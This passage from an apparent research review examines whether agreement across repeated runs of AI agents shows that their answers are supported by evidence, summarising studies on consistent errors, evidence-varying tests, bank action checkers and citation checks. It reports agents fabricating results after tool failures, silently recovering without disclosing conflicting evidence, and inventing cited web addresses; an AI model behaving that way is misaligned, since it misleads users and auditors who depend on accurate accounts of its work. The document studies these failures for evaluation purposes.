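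A result can also repeat because every run has the same measurement fault. *MuninAI* (2026) describes an agent for research groups and compares it with a simpler system, using a model to judge each claim against the documents retrieved in the same run. In the first comparison, the logs for every run left out the passages retrieved at some stages, so the judge could not credit claims based on them. This comparison found no difference in how well the documents supported the two systems' claims, and the result recurred on two models across three independent runs.

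Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, tested whether agreement between sampled answers predicts support from evidence. They did not study agents, and the model was given its passages rather than having to search for them. People had checked the answers against those passages, and in one set, 510 of 989 answers contained unsupported text. The researchers' own detector, which traces the parts of the input that each part of an answer draws on, performed better overall than SelfCheckGPT and another detector based on agreement. Agreement therefore misses some of the available information about support, though it may still carry some.

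Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, treat support and truth as separate quantities:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true | unsupported)

Fadeeva and colleagues use a model to compare a claim with the retrieved passages and estimate the probability that the passages support it. For short answers, they then use agreement between samples to help estimate whether the claim is true, first assuming that the passages support it and then assuming that they don't. They don't use agreement to judge support itself. They found that this method detected false claims better than existing methods did.

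### Agreement and accuracy in search agents

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) is the largest study of accuracy. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, or 8,000 runs in total. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The agent could search for titles, open a paragraph or give its answer. Mehta counted the different paths an agent took in its ten runs on each question, and compared questions with at most two paths to those with at least four.

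| Model | Accuracy, at most two paths | Accuracy, at least four paths | Correlation of path count with accuracy, controlling for difficulty | Questions consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | −0.49 | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | −0.16 | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.01 | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | −0.16 | 5.5% |

Every model was much more accurate on questions where its path varied little, but much of this gap comes from differences in question difficulty. With difficulty held constant, the relation remained strong only for Gemini. A correlation of −0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variance in accuracy. The relation disappeared for Claude, and Mehta attributes this to Claude's high accuracy, which left little variation to explain.

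The control for difficulty is imperfect. Mehta defined a question's difficulty as the average accuracy of all four models on it, including the model being tested. Controlling for difficulty may therefore remove part of a real relation.

On the 36 hardest questions, models were often wrong even when their runs followed few paths. In 61 pairs of a model and a hard question, the runs followed at most two paths, and the most common answer was marked wrong under the scoring rule in 52 of them. About 30% of these 52 were scoring mistakes, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul", which leaves real errors in about 36 of the 61 pairs. With a more lenient scoring rule, questions with fewer paths again had higher accuracy for all four models. The last column of the table uses the original rule, so it probably overstates how often the models were consistently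 wrong.

Newer models have replaced all four. Mehta also ran the four on software repair tasks, where they ranked in the same order of consistency. That test had success rates for only ten of its 50 tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether consistency predicts success.

### Answering only when three runs agree

Mehta also tested running the agent three times and giving an answer only if all three runs returned the same one. The last column below is calculated from the others.

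| Model | One run | Majority of three | All three agree | Share of questions answered | One run, on the questions held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 70% |

Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the models, but it tripled the cost and left roughly four in ten questions or more unanswered. About one in eight of the answers given was still wrong, and many of those withheld were probably right. Taking the majority answer helped much less. Mehta's explanation is that a vote cannot correct an early wrong step that leads most runs to the same wrong answer, which often happens.

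The rule hardly helped Gemini, even though Gemini had the largest difference in accuracy between questions with few paths and questions with many. A tester could therefore have used the number of paths to spot likely errors that decision agreement did not reveal.

Agreement still predicted correct answers better than the models' own confidence ratings did. In a comparison of three models, agreement was lower for a wrong answer than for a right one 65% to 74% of the time. Confidence ratings were lower for the wrong answer only 48% to 55% of the time, about the same as chance.

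Mehta compared the answers with a reference, not with the paragraphs the agent had opened, so none of these results measure whether the evidence supported the answers. HotpotQA is based on Wikipedia, which these models had probably read in training, so an agent could open the wrong paragraph and still answer correctly from memory.

### Tool order and arguments

Yagubyan found a similar relation in office tasks. A run counted as correct if it called every required tool, gave acceptable arguments and completed its answer. Across combinations of model and task, agreement in tool order had a correlation of 0.32 with success. Combinations with high agreement succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for those with low agreement. Agreement in arguments had a correlation of only 0.12 with success, which was not statistically significant.

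Part of the first relation comes from the scoring, because a run that skips a required tool fails automatically and also lowers agreement in tool order if other runs called that tool. Yagubyan also did not control for difficulty. Vague requests, such as asking for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, produced less consistent tool orders than precise ones, and they may also have been harder to complete. Newer models have since replaced all six that were tested.

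Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that tool order matters. Six models and 19 tasks give at most 114 combinations, so a correlation of 0.12 is also compatible with a true value of about 0.3.

Varied tool arguments can change the evidence even if they don't reduce success. Yagubyan's simulated tools tolerated some variation, such as "alice" for "Alice". The search tool in Claude Sonnet 5's data-quality case did not, so runs that reached the same decision had different evidence. Scoring only the decision would not have shown this difference.

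The two studies also differ on the value of early monitoring. Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, and recommends checking only the first one or two tool calls against a reference run. In Mehta's data, ranking answers by agreement at the second step put a right answer above a wrong one only 49% to 60% of the time. Checking the first steps can therefore show that runs differ without showing which answers are wrong.

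### When consistent models make more mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found an association in the opposite direction. They measured consistency by asking a model to produce something and then check it, not by comparing repeated runs. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers the new question. It is consistent if it chooses "none of the above".

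The study compared this consistency score with how often ten models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, using 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept. After controlling for accuracy on medical exam questions, a 0.1 rise in consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (p = 0.036).

The association holds between models but not within them. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within the same model, the increase in odds fell to about 1.5%, indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.66). A model's consistency on a concept therefore did not predict whether it would make mistakes about that concept. The association between models rests on only ten models, which may differ from one another in many ways besides consistency and have all since been replaced by newer ones.

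The association also depends heavily on one of the twelve tests, which concerns correct answers with incomplete explanations, and it weakened substantially without that test. The researchers could not fully separate consistency from a general tendency to answer "yes" when checking. A model that approves whatever it wrote would look consistent, but it would also approve its own mistakes.

### How common consistent errors are

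Estimates of how often models repeat the same error depend on the definition. Tan and colleagues count a wrong answer only if 15 further samples all have the same meaning. Darshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, use a looser definition, under which at least two of three samples must give similar wrong answers and none may be right. By this definition, between 16% and 77% of errors were repeated, depending on the model and question set. For example, a model asked which sport Masahito Noto plays answered "baseball" three times, although he plays football.

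How often models repeat their errors also depends on the questions. Ganesh and colleagues compared two benchmarks on which models had similar accuracy, between 25% and 30%. The models mostly repeated their errors on the benchmark about common misconceptions, but their answers on the medical one often changed when the researchers altered the prompt, for instance by shuffling the options. Some medical errors were stable too. In a case about a pregnant woman, one version of Llama 3 8B chose the drug tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy, regardless of how the options were ordered. Another version changed its answer with the order.

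Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. Mehta's agents showed a similar pattern. Claude was more accurate overall than Llama, but 61% of its errors were consistent, compared with 25% of Llama's. If this pattern continues in newer models, checking for agreement will catch a smaller share of their errors. Neither study shows that it does, because newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

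Detectors based on agreement perform very badly on consistent errors. The next table shows how often they ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one (chance is 50%).

| Study | Consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy | 36% to 54% | 82% to 92% |
| Darshan and colleagues, disagreement between answers | 34% to 55% | 80% to 96% |

Some of these results are worse than chance because correct answers sometimes vary, while consistent errors, by definition, vary little or not at all. Darshan and colleagues point out that this makes the comparison partly circular. They sorted the errors by how much the answers agreed, then tested a detector that measures almost the same thing.

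To reduce this problem, they kept the two groups of errors but replaced the detector with two others, one that compared the words of the full responses and one that compared their meaning. Both still did worse on repeated errors in all 12 combinations of model and question set, but the difference fell from 35–46 percentage points to 8–29. Repeated errors are thus harder to detect even with a fairer test, but by less than the table suggests.

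A second model can help detect some consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a detector on the internal states of two models, the one that wrote the answer and another that read it. The detector ranked a consistent error as more doubtful than a right answer between 79% and 93% of the time.

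*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) describes a method that needs only the original model. It makes small random changes to the model's internal representation of the question and measures how much the model's gradients change. The hypothesis is that a memorized error is more fragile than a well-learned fact. The method outperformed several existing detectors, including ones based on entropy. Both methods require access to a model's internals, which a bank that rents a model from a provider would not normally have.

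In all these studies of consistent errors except Mehta's, the models answered without tools. An agent can avoid some of these errors by looking up the answer, but it can also repeat an error by misreading the same document in every run. None of the studies measured how often that happens.

### Can accuracy stand in for evidence support?

The studies of accuracy would help answer the question about evidence support if accurate outputs were reliably well-supported ones. The sample of 100 replies in *Loyal Agents* makes it possible to check this for one small model. The categories described earlier cover 97 of the replies, and the table assumes that the other three had a wrong action and weak grounding:

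| | Well grounded | Weakly grounded | Share well grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action | 70 | 8 | 90% |
| Wrong action | 19 | 3 | 86% |

An action's correctness was almost uncorrelated with its grounding. The correlation was about 0.05, though with only 100 replies the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.24.

Comparing models gives a different result. In the main experiment of *Loyal Agents*, models chose an option and cited evidence for their reasons, while the prompt also contained material meant to mislead them. A choice was accurate if it matched the option the legitimate evidence favoured. A language model judged whether that evidence supported each stated reason, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with human ratings on a sample of 60.

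| Model | Accurate choices | Support for stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.7% | 62.0% |
| Marin 8B | 51.6% | 46.3% |
| Marin 8B, after training | 80.5% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 71.3% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, after training | 65.7% | 90.6% |

Among the first five models, the more accurate ones also tended to give better-supported reasons, with a correlation of 0.92. But after additional training that rewarded both correct choices and supported reasons, Llama gave better-supported reasons than Claude Opus 4.8 while being much less accurate. Some of the improvement in support came from giving fewer reasons, which leaves fewer chances to make an unsupported claim.

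Other comparisons show that systems with nearly equal accuracy can differ in support. The agent that Gupta and colleagues studied was 1.9 percentage points less accurate than the simpler system, but its support was 12.8 points lower. Its answers were also much more complete, and the additional claims may have been harder to support. *RAGentA* (2025) compared two systems that started from the same retrieved documents on 500 questions. Both scored 0.83 for correctness on a scale from −1 to 2, but their faithfulness scores were 0.70 and 0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1.

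An agent trained only to give right answers may still use evidence poorly. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) scored how faithful the reasoning of search agents trained this way was to the information they retrieved. On HotpotQA, the best of them scored only 0.59 out of 1, and better task performance did not reliably come with greater faithfulness.

Two positive correlations also don't guarantee a third. If agreement has a correlation of r₁ with accuracy, and accuracy has a correlation of r₂ with support, then the correlation between agreement and support lies between these limits:

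r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If r₁ is Yagubyan's 0.32 and r₂ is the 0.05 from the 100 replies, the correlation between agreement and support could be anything from −0.93 to 0.96. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different agents and tasks. With r₁ at 0.32, the correlation between accuracy and support would have to exceed about 0.95 to guarantee that agreement and support are positively related.

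## Experiments that change the evidence or train for agreement

Repeating a task can't show whether the evidence affected the answer, because the evidence stays the same or varies in uncontrolled ways. When a tester changes a decisive piece of evidence, an agent that uses it should change its answer, while one that ignores it will give the same answer and look consistent.

Suppose a tester gives the payment agent a match score of 0.42 in half of its runs and 0.91 in the other half, and the agent must either dismiss the alert or escalate it. The tester then compares pairs of runs:

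effect of the evidence = disagreement between runs with different scores − disagreement between runs with the same score

| Agent | Disagreement, same score | Disagreement, different scores | Effect of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the score correctly | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Always dismisses | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Reads the score, 20% random errors | 32% | 68% | 36 points |
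| Always reads the score the wrong way round | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

Without the subtraction, the agent that chooses at random would seem to respond to the evidence, since its decision changes in half of the pairs. Real agents vary enough for this to matter. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduced faults into agents' tools and found that two runs without a fault agreed only 63.3% of the time. The rest of the setup also has to stay fixed. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), for example, kept the prompt, the available actions and the step limit the same in every condition and changed only the tool results.

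An agent that always reads the score backwards is perfectly consistent and fully responsive to the evidence, but the evidence never supports what it says. A tester therefore also has to check whether the evidence supports each decision.

### Permitted, forbidden or missing evidence

Khatchadourian made this comparison in a banking test for *DFAH-Bench*. An assistant proposes an action, and a separate checker must block the action if the evidence rules it out, send it for review if required evidence is missing, and otherwise allow it.

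The test compared two checkers. The generative checker uses DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, a language model that writes out its decision. The typed-choice checker uses Jev, a model that returns one of the three categories and a probability for each.

Khatchadourian wrote 36 scenarios with three versions each, or 108 states in total. In one scenario, the assistant's proposed action is to give a customer a tool for creating a referral link, and the bank's policy ends new referrals on 15 September 2025. The three versions differ only in the clock tool's result. The right decision is to allow the action if the tool returns 13 September, block it if the tool returns 17 September, and send it for review if the tool returns "Current time unavailable". Other scenarios vary a customer's proof of identity, a requested email address or the terms of an offer.

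Each checker judged every state three times, or 324 requests, though a few produced no usable decision.

| Measure | Generative checker | Typed-choice checker |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with its own most common decision | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Decisions that matched the rule | 261 of 316 (82.6%) | 175 of 321 (54.5%) |
| States judged wrongly all three times | 9 of 101 | 46 of 105 |
| Approvals with evidence missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
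| Approvals of forbidden actions | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |
| Approvals of permitted actions | 106 of 106 | 67 of 107 |

The typed-choice checker was more consistent than the generative checker but matched the rule much less often. The averages imply that its three decisions were unanimous on at least 101 of the 105 states with complete results, and about 45% of those unanimous decisions were wrong. The generative checker was unanimous on 80 to 90 of its 101 complete states, and 10% to 11% of those decisions were wrong. A bank that skipped human review whenever three decisions agreed would therefore accept wrong decisions on 46 states with the typed-choice checker, about five times as many as the nine with the generative checker.

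Blocking an action and sending it for review both stop it, so confusing the two matters less than other mismatches. If we count them as the same decision, the generative checker was right 97.5% of the time and the typed-choice checker 76.3%. The typed-choice checker's remaining errors were 36 approvals with evidence missing and 40 refusals of permitted actions.

The evidence affected the typed-choice checker's decisions. It approved 63% of the permitted actions and none of the forbidden ones, but it also approved 33% of the actions for which it lacked a required fact.

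Matching the rule is a closer measure of evidence support than accuracy is in most studies of repeated runs, because the correct decision depends only on what the checker could see. But no independent expert reviewed the rule labels, and the provider may also have returned stored responses to repeated requests, which would inflate agreement. The few unusable decisions can't explain the difference between the two checkers. Even if all of them had gone against the generative checker and in favour of the typed-choice one, the generative checker would have matched the rule in 80.6% of requests and the typed-choice checker in 54.9%.

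Two systems are too few to establish a general trend. When two systems differ on both measures, the correlation between consistency and rule matching has to be either 1 or −1. Even if the two properties were unrelated, the more consistent system would match the rule less often about half the time. The 648 requests make each checker's scores more precise, but they don't increase the number of checkers, and the two differ in model, output format and much else. The test is still a counterexample to the idea that the more consistent system must be better supported.

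### The missing date

Khatchadourian also examined a banking task in which both checkers had approved a referral and the benchmark then scored the task as failed. To find out what the checkers had relied on, Khatchadourian took two moments from the task and varied the date, which was missing, before the offer expired, or after it expired. The checkers judged each version ten times, with and without the assistant's written reasons for proposing the action.

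The typed-choice checker approved all 40 requests that had no date. Its agreement was perfect, even though approval required a date. The generative checker approved 20 of the same 40, sent three for review and ran out of space before reaching a decision on the other 17.

When the date showed that the offer had expired, the generative checker blocked all 40 requests. The typed-choice checker approved 18 of 20 when its input included the assistant's reasons, and one of 20 when it didn't. The reasons may have influenced the checker more than the date did, though removing them also shortened the input. The result comes from one task chosen because something had gone wrong, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

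A checker should also keep its decision when a change is irrelevant. In a third test, Khatchadourian renamed identifiers and reformatted 44 situations from the banking experiment but kept their content the same. These changes altered the typed-choice checker's decisions more often than the generative checker's, by 10 percentage points after subtracting each checker's ordinary variation between repeats. The 95% interval is wide, from about 1 to 20 points, but the result suggests that a system that gives the same decision on identical requests may still be sensitive to details that should not matter.

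### Replacing one tool result

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* tests agents that search for information over several steps. The researchers took runs in which the agent had answered a HotpotQA question correctly, replaced one tool result the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with tools that worked normally. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of replacement.

The agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs judged. In 54.8% of the runs, more than three in five of those with correct answers, they did so without acknowledging that earlier evidence had been wrong. GPT-4.1 reached the correct answer in 94% to 98% of runs, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%. The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually didn't notice when it was wrong but fluently written.

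An unchanged answer is harder to interpret here than in the payment example, because the agents could search again. An agent might have found accurate evidence later and rightly preferred it, so that its answer is supported by what it retrieved. Or it might have known the answer from training and ignored what it read, in which case the run may contain no evidence for the answer. Both agents would give the same answer as in their original runs, so a tester would have to look for that answer in the later tool results to tell them apart.

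A silent recovery is also a problem for an auditor. If the payment agent receives a score of 0.91, searches again, gets 0.42 and reports only the second result, the auditor can't tell from the report that the evidence conflicted.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* also found that agents miss plausible errors. In 1,920 trials with six models, agents treated a fault as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool reported an error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault, so in some of the 58.8% they would probably have reported a problem even if the value had been correct.

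When the data they need are unavailable, some agents make them up. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly from tool faults 45.6% of the time, reported the failure 37.1% of the time and fabricated a result the other 17.3%. When the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, the rate of correct recovery stayed the same, but the fabrication rate rose to 25.6%. According to the paper, this is because written reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete before building on it.

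Agents can also trust a tool too much. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that answer questions about images using tools. In 309 calls, the tool's output was wrong but the agent would have answered correctly without it. The agent switched to a wrong answer after reading the output in 43 of these calls (13.9%). A support grader that compared the new answers only with the tool output could well rate them as fully supported, even though using that output made the agent less accurate.

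### Editing a model's own working

A model's intermediate notes can also serve as evidence for its final answer. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write structured notes before answering, then edited the notes and asked for the answer again. They chose tasks in which a fixed calculation turns the notes into an answer, so each edit implied exactly one new answer. In the grading task, a model marks six to eight statements about a student's chemistry answer as true or false. Each statement is worth a number of points, so changing one mark from true to false changes the correct total.

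The next table gives averages over the 12 models, calculated from their individual results.

| Task | Notes the model writes | Answer follows from its own notes | Answer follows both before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Marks on a rubric | 63% | 46% |
| Checking claims | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking statements against tables | A database query | 29% | 22% |
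| Predicting a program's output | Values at each step | 46% | 23% |

The consistency measured here is between a model's notes and its answer, not between repeated runs, but it can mislead in the same way. In the claim-checking task, 70% of answers would pass a check only of whether they fitted the notes, but fewer than half still fitted them after an edit.

Larger models were not always better. On the programming task, the largest Qwen3 model gave an answer that followed from its own notes 74% of the time, but it followed the edited notes only 17% of the time. The model could see the program and work out the output without the notes. Ignoring the edited notes was arguably reasonable, because they contradicted the program and the standard prompt included no warning that they might have been changed.

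Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This comparison may not be fair, because the researchers introduced errors into correct notes and fixed incorrect ones, and the incorrect notes probably came from harder cases.

Somov and colleagues then gave eight models a tool to do the final calculation. The model passed its marks to the tool, and the tool's result counted as the answer. The gap between the two measures in the table fell below three percentage points in most combinations of model and task. But two small models had gaps of 26 and 18 points on the grading task, probably because they struggled to write a correct tool call.

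Some of the earlier failures were therefore mistakes in calculation. On the programming task, the tool also prevented a shortcut, because the model had to give it the notes and couldn't substitute its own answer. A developer can use such a tool to make a system's answer depend on its evidence even if the model would otherwise ignore it. For example, the payment agent could pass the match score to a program that compares it with the threshold, though it could still pass the wrong score.

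### Reading the right value and writing the wrong one

Changing only how the evidence reaches an agent can also change its answer. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required PHREEQC, a water chemistry simulator that always produces the same result from the same input.

PHREEQC writes a long report. In one condition, the agent received the report directly. In another, it received a table of contents and had to open the sections it needed. The agent could also have PHREEQC save chosen values to a second file, where they appeared with more digits.

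One question asked for the pH of a solution. The report gave 2.751, which was the correct option, and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 never opened the report. It read the second file, cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750.

GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 skipped the report in 42% to 60% of runs when they had to open it themselves, and usually read their own file. In some of these runs, rounding the longer number led to the right option and truncating it led to a wrong one. GPT-5.2 chose the truncated number in 26 of 35 such runs, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, GPT-5.4 in 15 of 31 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35.

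This kind of error is likely to recur, because cutting the same number always gives the same wrong answer. If GPT-5.2 read the longer number in three independent runs and had a 74% chance of cutting it each time (the rate in 26 of 35 cases), all three runs would give the same wrong answer about 41% of the time. The agent would have retrieved the correct value in each run, but a grader with a strict rounding rule would still mark all three answers as unsupported.

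Two instructions helped to locate the cause. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| Condition | Runs that skipped the report | Runs that chose the cut number | Correct answers after seeing the right value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent receives the report directly | 0% | 2 of 3 | 94.4% |
| Agent has to open the report | 60.3% | 26 of 35 | 82.4% |
| The same, with an instruction to round correctly | 55.1% | 17 of 25 | 81.5% |
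| The same, with an instruction to answer from the report | 0% | None at risk | 98.8% |

Telling the agent to round did not help. Telling it to answer from the report solved the problem, because the report already gave the value to the right number of digits. The main cause was therefore the agent's choice of file, though this choice led to errors because the model tended to cut off digits instead of rounding.

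The researchers also ruled out differences in the simulations as the explanation. On 131 questions, they stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation, then continued each run three times with the report given to it directly and three times with the report left for it to open. It answered 71.2% correctly when it received the report directly and 61.8% when it had to open it, a difference of 9.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5).

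### Evidence that agents receive but ignore

Some agents keep records of earlier tasks and consult them later. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether the content of these records affects performance. Performance usually fell sharply when they removed or replaced detailed records of past runs, but barely changed when they replaced short summaries of lessons learned with unrelated text or meaningless symbols.

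In one system, where the summaries were the only records, deleting them reduced success, but replacing their content made little difference. Having some text in that position seemed to help more than its content did. A test that only compared the agent with and without summaries would wrongly suggest that it used their content.

Models may be more likely to ignore evidence when they already have a plausible guess. Among the 17 models in Soni's *ToolFailBench* that rarely called tools unnecessarily, the median model left out the tool's result in 12.24% of finance tasks but only 0.68% of cybersecurity tasks. The finance tasks asked for figures such as share prices, and a model may remember old values for these. Given such a large difference between fields, a bank would be unwise to rely on tests of evidence use from another field.

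Removing evidence can also show how much it contributes. In *Learning to Seek Evidence*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an agent that examines chest X-rays and chooses which visual evidence to use. They measured its predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Seeking evidence improved the score from 0.491 to 0.403, and hiding the evidence the agent had chosen worsened the score by 0.029. The evidence had some effect on average, but this doesn't show that it affected any particular diagnosis.

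### Training a model to agree with itself

If consistency led to evidence support, training a model to be more consistent should make its answers better supported. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) introduces Con-RAG, a consistency training method for systems that retrieve documents and answer from them. It trains for agreement between answers to different wordings of a question, not between repeated runs of the same wording.

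For each training question, the researchers used six wordings. The system retrieved documents for each wording, and the model wrote four answers to each. Every answer then earned a reward:

reward = average similarity to the answers given to the other wordings

The researchers measured similarity by word overlap, which is quick to calculate. To save time, they compared each answer with only a random sample of the others. Training then made the model more likely to give answers that scored higher than its other answers to the same wording of a question.

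This reward does not depend on the documents. Suppose the payment agent receives three wordings of a request and dismisses the alert for two of them but escalates it for the third. If similarity is 1 for the same decision and 0 for different ones, each dismissal gets a reward of 0.5 because it matches one of the other two decisions. The escalation gets 0, even if it is the only decision the evidence supports.

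A model that gave the same answer to every question would earn the highest possible reward. To prevent this, the researchers added an equally weighted reward for matching a reference answer on questions with short answers. For questions with long answers, they used no references and instead penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B before and after training. A language model judged whether the answers to different wordings of a question gave the same information. For the first four question sets, accuracy is the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, and for the last two, it is the share that a language model judged correct.

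| Question set | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% | 91.3% | 56% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 62.5% | 73.6% | 37% | 45% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5% | 77.8% | 28% | 39% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2% | 72.3% | 8% | 23% |
| ELI5 (long answers) | 62.8% | 72.7% | 74% | 78% |
| Natural Questions (long answers) | 53.2% | 59.3% | 61% | 59% |

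Consistency rose on all six sets and accuracy on five. But the large gains in accuracy came from the sets where training rewarded correct answers as well as agreement. Where training rewarded only agreement, accuracy rose by four points on one set and fell by two on the other.

A test on TriviaQA with a smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B, separated the two rewards. Training for agreement alone produced 51.5% accuracy and 79.0% consistency, while training for accuracy alone produced 54.0% accuracy and 75.0% consistency. Combining the rewards raised accuracy to 60.0% and consistency to 81.8%, so rewarding agreement can help a model learn to answer correctly when it also has references to learn from.

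A model can give consistent answers that are mostly wrong. When the trained Llama model received the same documents for every wording of a MuSiQue question, its answers agreed 92.7% of the time. Its accuracy on that set was 23%, or 25% if any answer containing the reference answer counted as correct.

Con-RAG's results don't show whether training for agreement improves evidence support, because the evaluation didn't measure whether the retrieved documents supported the answers. The training could even reduce support. Before training, the documents retrieved for two wordings of a question overlapped by only 27% to 52% on average, depending on the question set. If one wording retrieves a sanctions list with a score of 0.42 and another retrieves a list with 0.93, a faithful agent should report different scores, but Con-RAG's reward would favour reporting the same score both times. But if both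 sets of documents support the same answer, the reward could teach the model to overlook irrelevant differences in wording. Finding out which happens more often would require grading support before and after training.

### Other ways to make models consistent

Prompts can also make a model more consistent without training. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked models to sort the information in a problem into facts, assumptions and emotional signals before deciding. They tested 26 models in Korean on decisions that students face, such as how to resolve an ethical conflict.

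The prompt reduced variation between runs in most models, including in all 12 comparisons with newer models. Newer models also reversed their decisions less often when they saw their own previous answer (6.9%, down from 38.5%). In a further test, a prompt that imposed a structure without the three categories produced about 45% of the improvement in consistency between runs, so that share came from the fixed format and the rest from separating facts from assumptions.

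Lee and Park state that their results don't show that reasoning or decisions improved. A model could put the same false statement under "facts" in every run. Separating facts from assumptions might make unsupported claims easier to spot, but Lee and Park did not test this.

Somov and colleagues measured how models responded to changed evidence before and after training, but they did not train for agreement between runs. They trained two models on pairs of responses to edited notes, rewarding the response that followed the edit over the one that kept the original answer. On the grading task, the share of cases in which Qwen3 8B's answer followed from the notes both before and after an edit rose from 52% to 73% after training.

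On the claim-checking task, the same kind of training raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 63% to 92%, and the share of answers that followed from its own notes from 72% to 93%. But the share that followed from the notes both before and after the notes were edited went from 31% to 29%. A developer who looked only at the first two measures would see a large improvement, even though the model was no more likely to change its answer when its notes changed.

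## What is seen in working research agents and deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the evidence and knew what it said. A commercial research agent searches the live web and may cite a hundred pages in one report, most of which the user will never open. A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. A program can detect most missing pages, but a person or a model has to read the page to find an unsupported claim.

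### Citations to missing pages

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses cited by ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If a page did not load, they checked the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, to see whether it had once existed. If there was no archived copy, they concluded that the model had probably invented the address. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses failed to load, and 3% to 13% also had no archived copy. The table shows five of the ten systems.

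| System | Failed to load | Also had no archived copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |

About two thirds of OpenAI Deep Research's dead links had once worked, so the agent probably found them through an outdated search index. None of GPT-4o's dead links had an archived copy. But the archive is incomplete, and a real page that it never copied would be counted as invented. This error inflates the estimates, which Rao and colleagues call conservative.

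They also gave three newer models a tool that checks web addresses, so the models could replace bad ones before finishing. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't determine whether another 10% to 20% of addresses worked, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged.

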